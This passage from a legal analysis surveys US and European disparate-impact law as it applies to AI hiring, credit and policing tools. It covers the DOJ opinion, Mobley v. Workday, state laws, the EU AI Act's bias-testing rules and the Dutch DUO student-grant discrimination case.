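The opinion is right that an employer who fears a lawsuit over a racial gap may well respond by paying attention to race. The Supreme Court acknowledged this in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, when it warned that liability based only on a statistical gap would raise "serious constitutional questions".

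But the Court upheld disparate-impact claims in that case, with safeguards, and a gap alone does not create liability under Title VII. An employer can keep a practice with a large racial gap if the practice is necessary and no good alternative exists. Under *Ricci*, an employer who sees a gap and discards the results because of race can already lose in court.

The office's reading is difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*. In that case the Supreme Court struck down requirements for a high school diploma and aptitude tests, and the office now presumes both to be job related. The Court also said that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation". The office answers that Duke Power's history of segregation made deliberate discrimination a serious risk in any case. That is a fair account of the facts, but the Court ruled against the company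 even though it accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent.

The 1991 amendment is another obstacle, because Congress wrote the employer's burden into the statute and used the word "necessity". The office reads this as covering anything "rational, convenient, or helpful", citing older cases that used "necessary" loosely. That reading is possible but odd for a provision that Congress passed to make the employer's defence harder to establish than it was under *Wards Cove*.

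Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, law professors at Washington University in St. Louis and Columbia, published a reply in November. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the office misdescribes the standard of proof and invents a conflict with equal protection. They say that Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They add that Congress had the power to enact the standard under both its authority over commerce and the Fourteenth Amendment.

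Their objection about evidence is strong. The office relies on court decisions and legal commentary, and one fire department's mistake is weak evidence of how often employers react that way. Measuring that would require data on hiring before and after such lawsuits. But a court that thinks the incentive itself is unconstitutional may not ask how often employers act on it, and after *Callais* the Supreme Court could well be receptive to that view.

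Until then, the opinion has limited force. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as "neither a judicial finding nor a legislative change". It leaves private and state-law claims in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* advises employers that the opinion may make little or no difference in court.

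An employer who relied on the opinion could therefore satisfy the commission and still lose a lawsuit brought by an applicant. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former leaders of the commission have called the opinion a risk to employers.

The office's position also creates a difficulty for developers who look for less discriminatory models, because it treats even a race-neutral choice as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to change the racial balance. A developer who trains a hundred models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap comes close to doing that. Yet if the developer doesn't look for a less discriminatory model, a private claimant could sue its client for that failure. *Ricci* offers some protection, because the Court said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups while they are designing it. Picking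 a model before anyone applies is therefore easier to defend than changing scores people have already received.

### The wider federal retreat

The opinion followed an April 2025 executive order in which President Donald Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In October 2026, the commission sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, presumably the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

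In August, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also abandoned disparate-impact cases. It argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

Evidence may become scarcer too. On 21 July, the EEOC voted to propose ending the reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex, and related record-keeping duties. The law firm Seyfarth (2026) stressed that the existing duties would continue until the commission completed the rule-making. The reports cover employees, not rejected applicants, so they cannot show how a screening tool treated applicants, but they help outsiders identify employers worth investigating.

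The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and no agency can overrule that. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does too. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under that Act, proposed a rule stating that it does not. A borrower who objects to a mortgage model's use of postcodes may therefore have a stronger claim under housing law than under credit law.

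People scored by courts and police have less protection under US discrimination law than any of these groups, although the strongest evidence about arrest records concerns decisions about them. Title VII covers employment, so a defendant cannot use it to challenge a risk assessment. Title VI of the same Act covers bodies that receive federal money, including many police forces, but the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. A constitutional claim requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. A defendant could therefore prove that patrols had inflated a score and still have no federal claim of race discrimination, unless someone had intended that result.

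### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private case concerns Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after employers that used the software repeatedly rejected him. The proposed class action alleges discrimination against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers. Without that theory, an applicant who applied to a hundred companies might have to sue each one separately. In 2025, she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of a much larger group of applicants aged 40 and over.

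On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' newly added claims. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law could not apply to people outside the state who sought jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. If that reasoning holds, applicants in states with weak laws could sue California-based software companies under California law.

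Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim about "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. Parental leave, prison or a long job search can also cause a gap, so gaps identify disabled people poorly. The claim does not depend on a perfect match, because the Americans with Disabilities Act, the federal law at issue, forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

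Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools do not make hiring decisions and that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The second statement could help answer a claim of disparate treatment, but it does not answer a claim of disparate impact.

None of these rulings found that the software discriminates, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. The case was still pending in August 2026, when *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* (Bramwell, 2026) described its possible consequences as far-reaching. The plaintiffs will still need to show how the software affected different groups and that a particular feature of it caused those effects.

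In its June opinion, the office confined its argument to Title VII and set aside age discrimination, because age classifications are less suspect under the Constitution than racial ones. The claims about age and disability could therefore survive even if the Supreme Court narrowed *Griggs*. But an employer can defeat an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity.

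Few similar suits exist. Applicants often do not know that software rejected them, and those who suspect it cannot see other applicants' scores.

### State laws

States can avoid some of these problems of proof by banning an input. Illinois, like California, generally forbids employers to use arrest records in hiring. An applicant in Illinois has to prove only that the employer used the record, and does not have to prove the size of the racial gap, its cause or whether the employer had alternatives.

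Since January 2026, Illinois has also forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for one. An employer who uses ZIP codes in order to exclude Black applicants clearly breaks the ZIP code rule. If a model uses ZIP codes to estimate commuting time and they also reveal race, a court would have to decide whether the employer has used them "as a proxy", a question that divides philosophers and lawyers. The ban on discriminatory effects could still apply in that case, and it would also cover a model that replaced ZIP codes with other clues to where people live.

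Colorado tried a broader approach in 2024, with a law that would have made developers and users of high-risk AI take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite it. Unlike a ban on an input, a duty of care lets a company comply by testing and documenting its system, even if some disparity remains.

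### The burden of proof in Europe

In Europe, once an applicant has raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, the employer has to prove that its rule is a necessary means to a legitimate aim. A rule is not necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim, so the employer has to address alternatives in its defence. In the warehouse example, a US claimant would have to show that a rule about recent theft convictions would work equally well, whereas a European employer would have to explain why it did not adopt such a rule.

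The hard part for a claimant is raising the presumption of discrimination, because many European employers hold no data on ethnic origin and an applicant sees only one decision. The Court of Justice made this easier in two cases that predate modern screening software. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The court held that the employer then had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the file of the person who got the job, but that a national court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information.

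By analogy, an employer should not benefit from being unable to explain its model. But in *Danfoss* the women already had average pay figures, and *Meister* leaves much to the national judge. An applicant who has neither statistics nor an explanation may still lose. The shift in the burden of proof also does not apply in criminal proceedings, so defendants are again worse placed than job applicants.

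### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, could produce some of the missing evidence. It requires providers of high-risk systems to document those systems and examine their data for bias, including bias likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that rely solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A tool that also relies on verifiable facts about criminal activity may fall outside the ban and count as high risk instead.

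Under the Act as adopted, most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The older directives on discrimination apply whatever the date, since they cover decisions made by either a person or a machine.

Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act barely defines how to examine bias. They also criticise legislation and technical standards for emphasising whether the data include enough people from each group, since false labels could do far more damage than underrepresentation in their experiments. A provider could therefore collect a representative set of arrest records and still train a badly biased model. Ceccon and colleagues propose that providers publish a "Data Bias Profile" with separate measures of underrepresentation, label bias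 and proxies, calculated without outside information. Regulators could compare these profiles, but researchers have needed outside information to find label bias in arrest records.

To test whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a provider needs to know people's ethnic origin, which EU data protection law normally forbids it to process. The AI Act allows an exception for high-risk systems when processing such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must then restrict access to the data, not pass them to others, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Data on age and sex do not have this special protection, so providers can usually test for age and sex bias more easily.

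A bank that has never asked customers about their ethnic origin still has to ask them, estimate it or find another source before it can run the test that the exception permits.

### The Dutch student-grant case

Dutch investigators found another source when they examined fraud checks on student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. DUO, the government agency that pays the grants, sends inspectors to check whether some students really live at the address they gave.

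Between 2012 and 2023, DUO used a simple scoring rule to help choose whom to visit. Students at vocational colleges scored higher than university students, younger students higher than older ones, and students who lived close to their parents higher than those who lived far away. Staff then chose whom to investigate from among the high scorers. The rule did not use nationality, ethnic origin or country of birth.

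In 2023, Dutch journalists reported that students accused of fraud overwhelmingly had a migration background. DUO could not check this because it did not record students' migration backgrounds. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked the students to population records that show where they and their parents were born. It released only group totals, so the auditors could measure the disparity without learning any individual student's background.

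The analysis found that students with a non-European migration background received high scores from the rule, and visits from inspectors, more often than students of Dutch origin. Part of the explanation is that they are more likely to attend vocational colleges, so a criterion about education also carried information about origin.

In March 2024, an external investigation for the education ministry concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated, and the minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised. Later that year, the Dutch data protection authority also found the selection discriminatory. In November 2024, the government set aside €61 million to refund fines and reclaimed grants to more than 10,000 students.

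Some of the criteria had some logic. A student registered two streets from the family home may be more likely to live in the family home than one registered in another city. But DUO had not properly established that its criteria justified the unequal burden. Its fraud findings could not easily have established this, because inspectors discover fraud only among the students they visit. Random visits would have provided a fairer comparison.

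Linking records worked because a public agency willingly handed over a full list of students and the Netherlands has a population register that covers their parents. A rejected job applicant has neither, and a court or regulator would have to obtain the employer's list before anyone could measure the gap.
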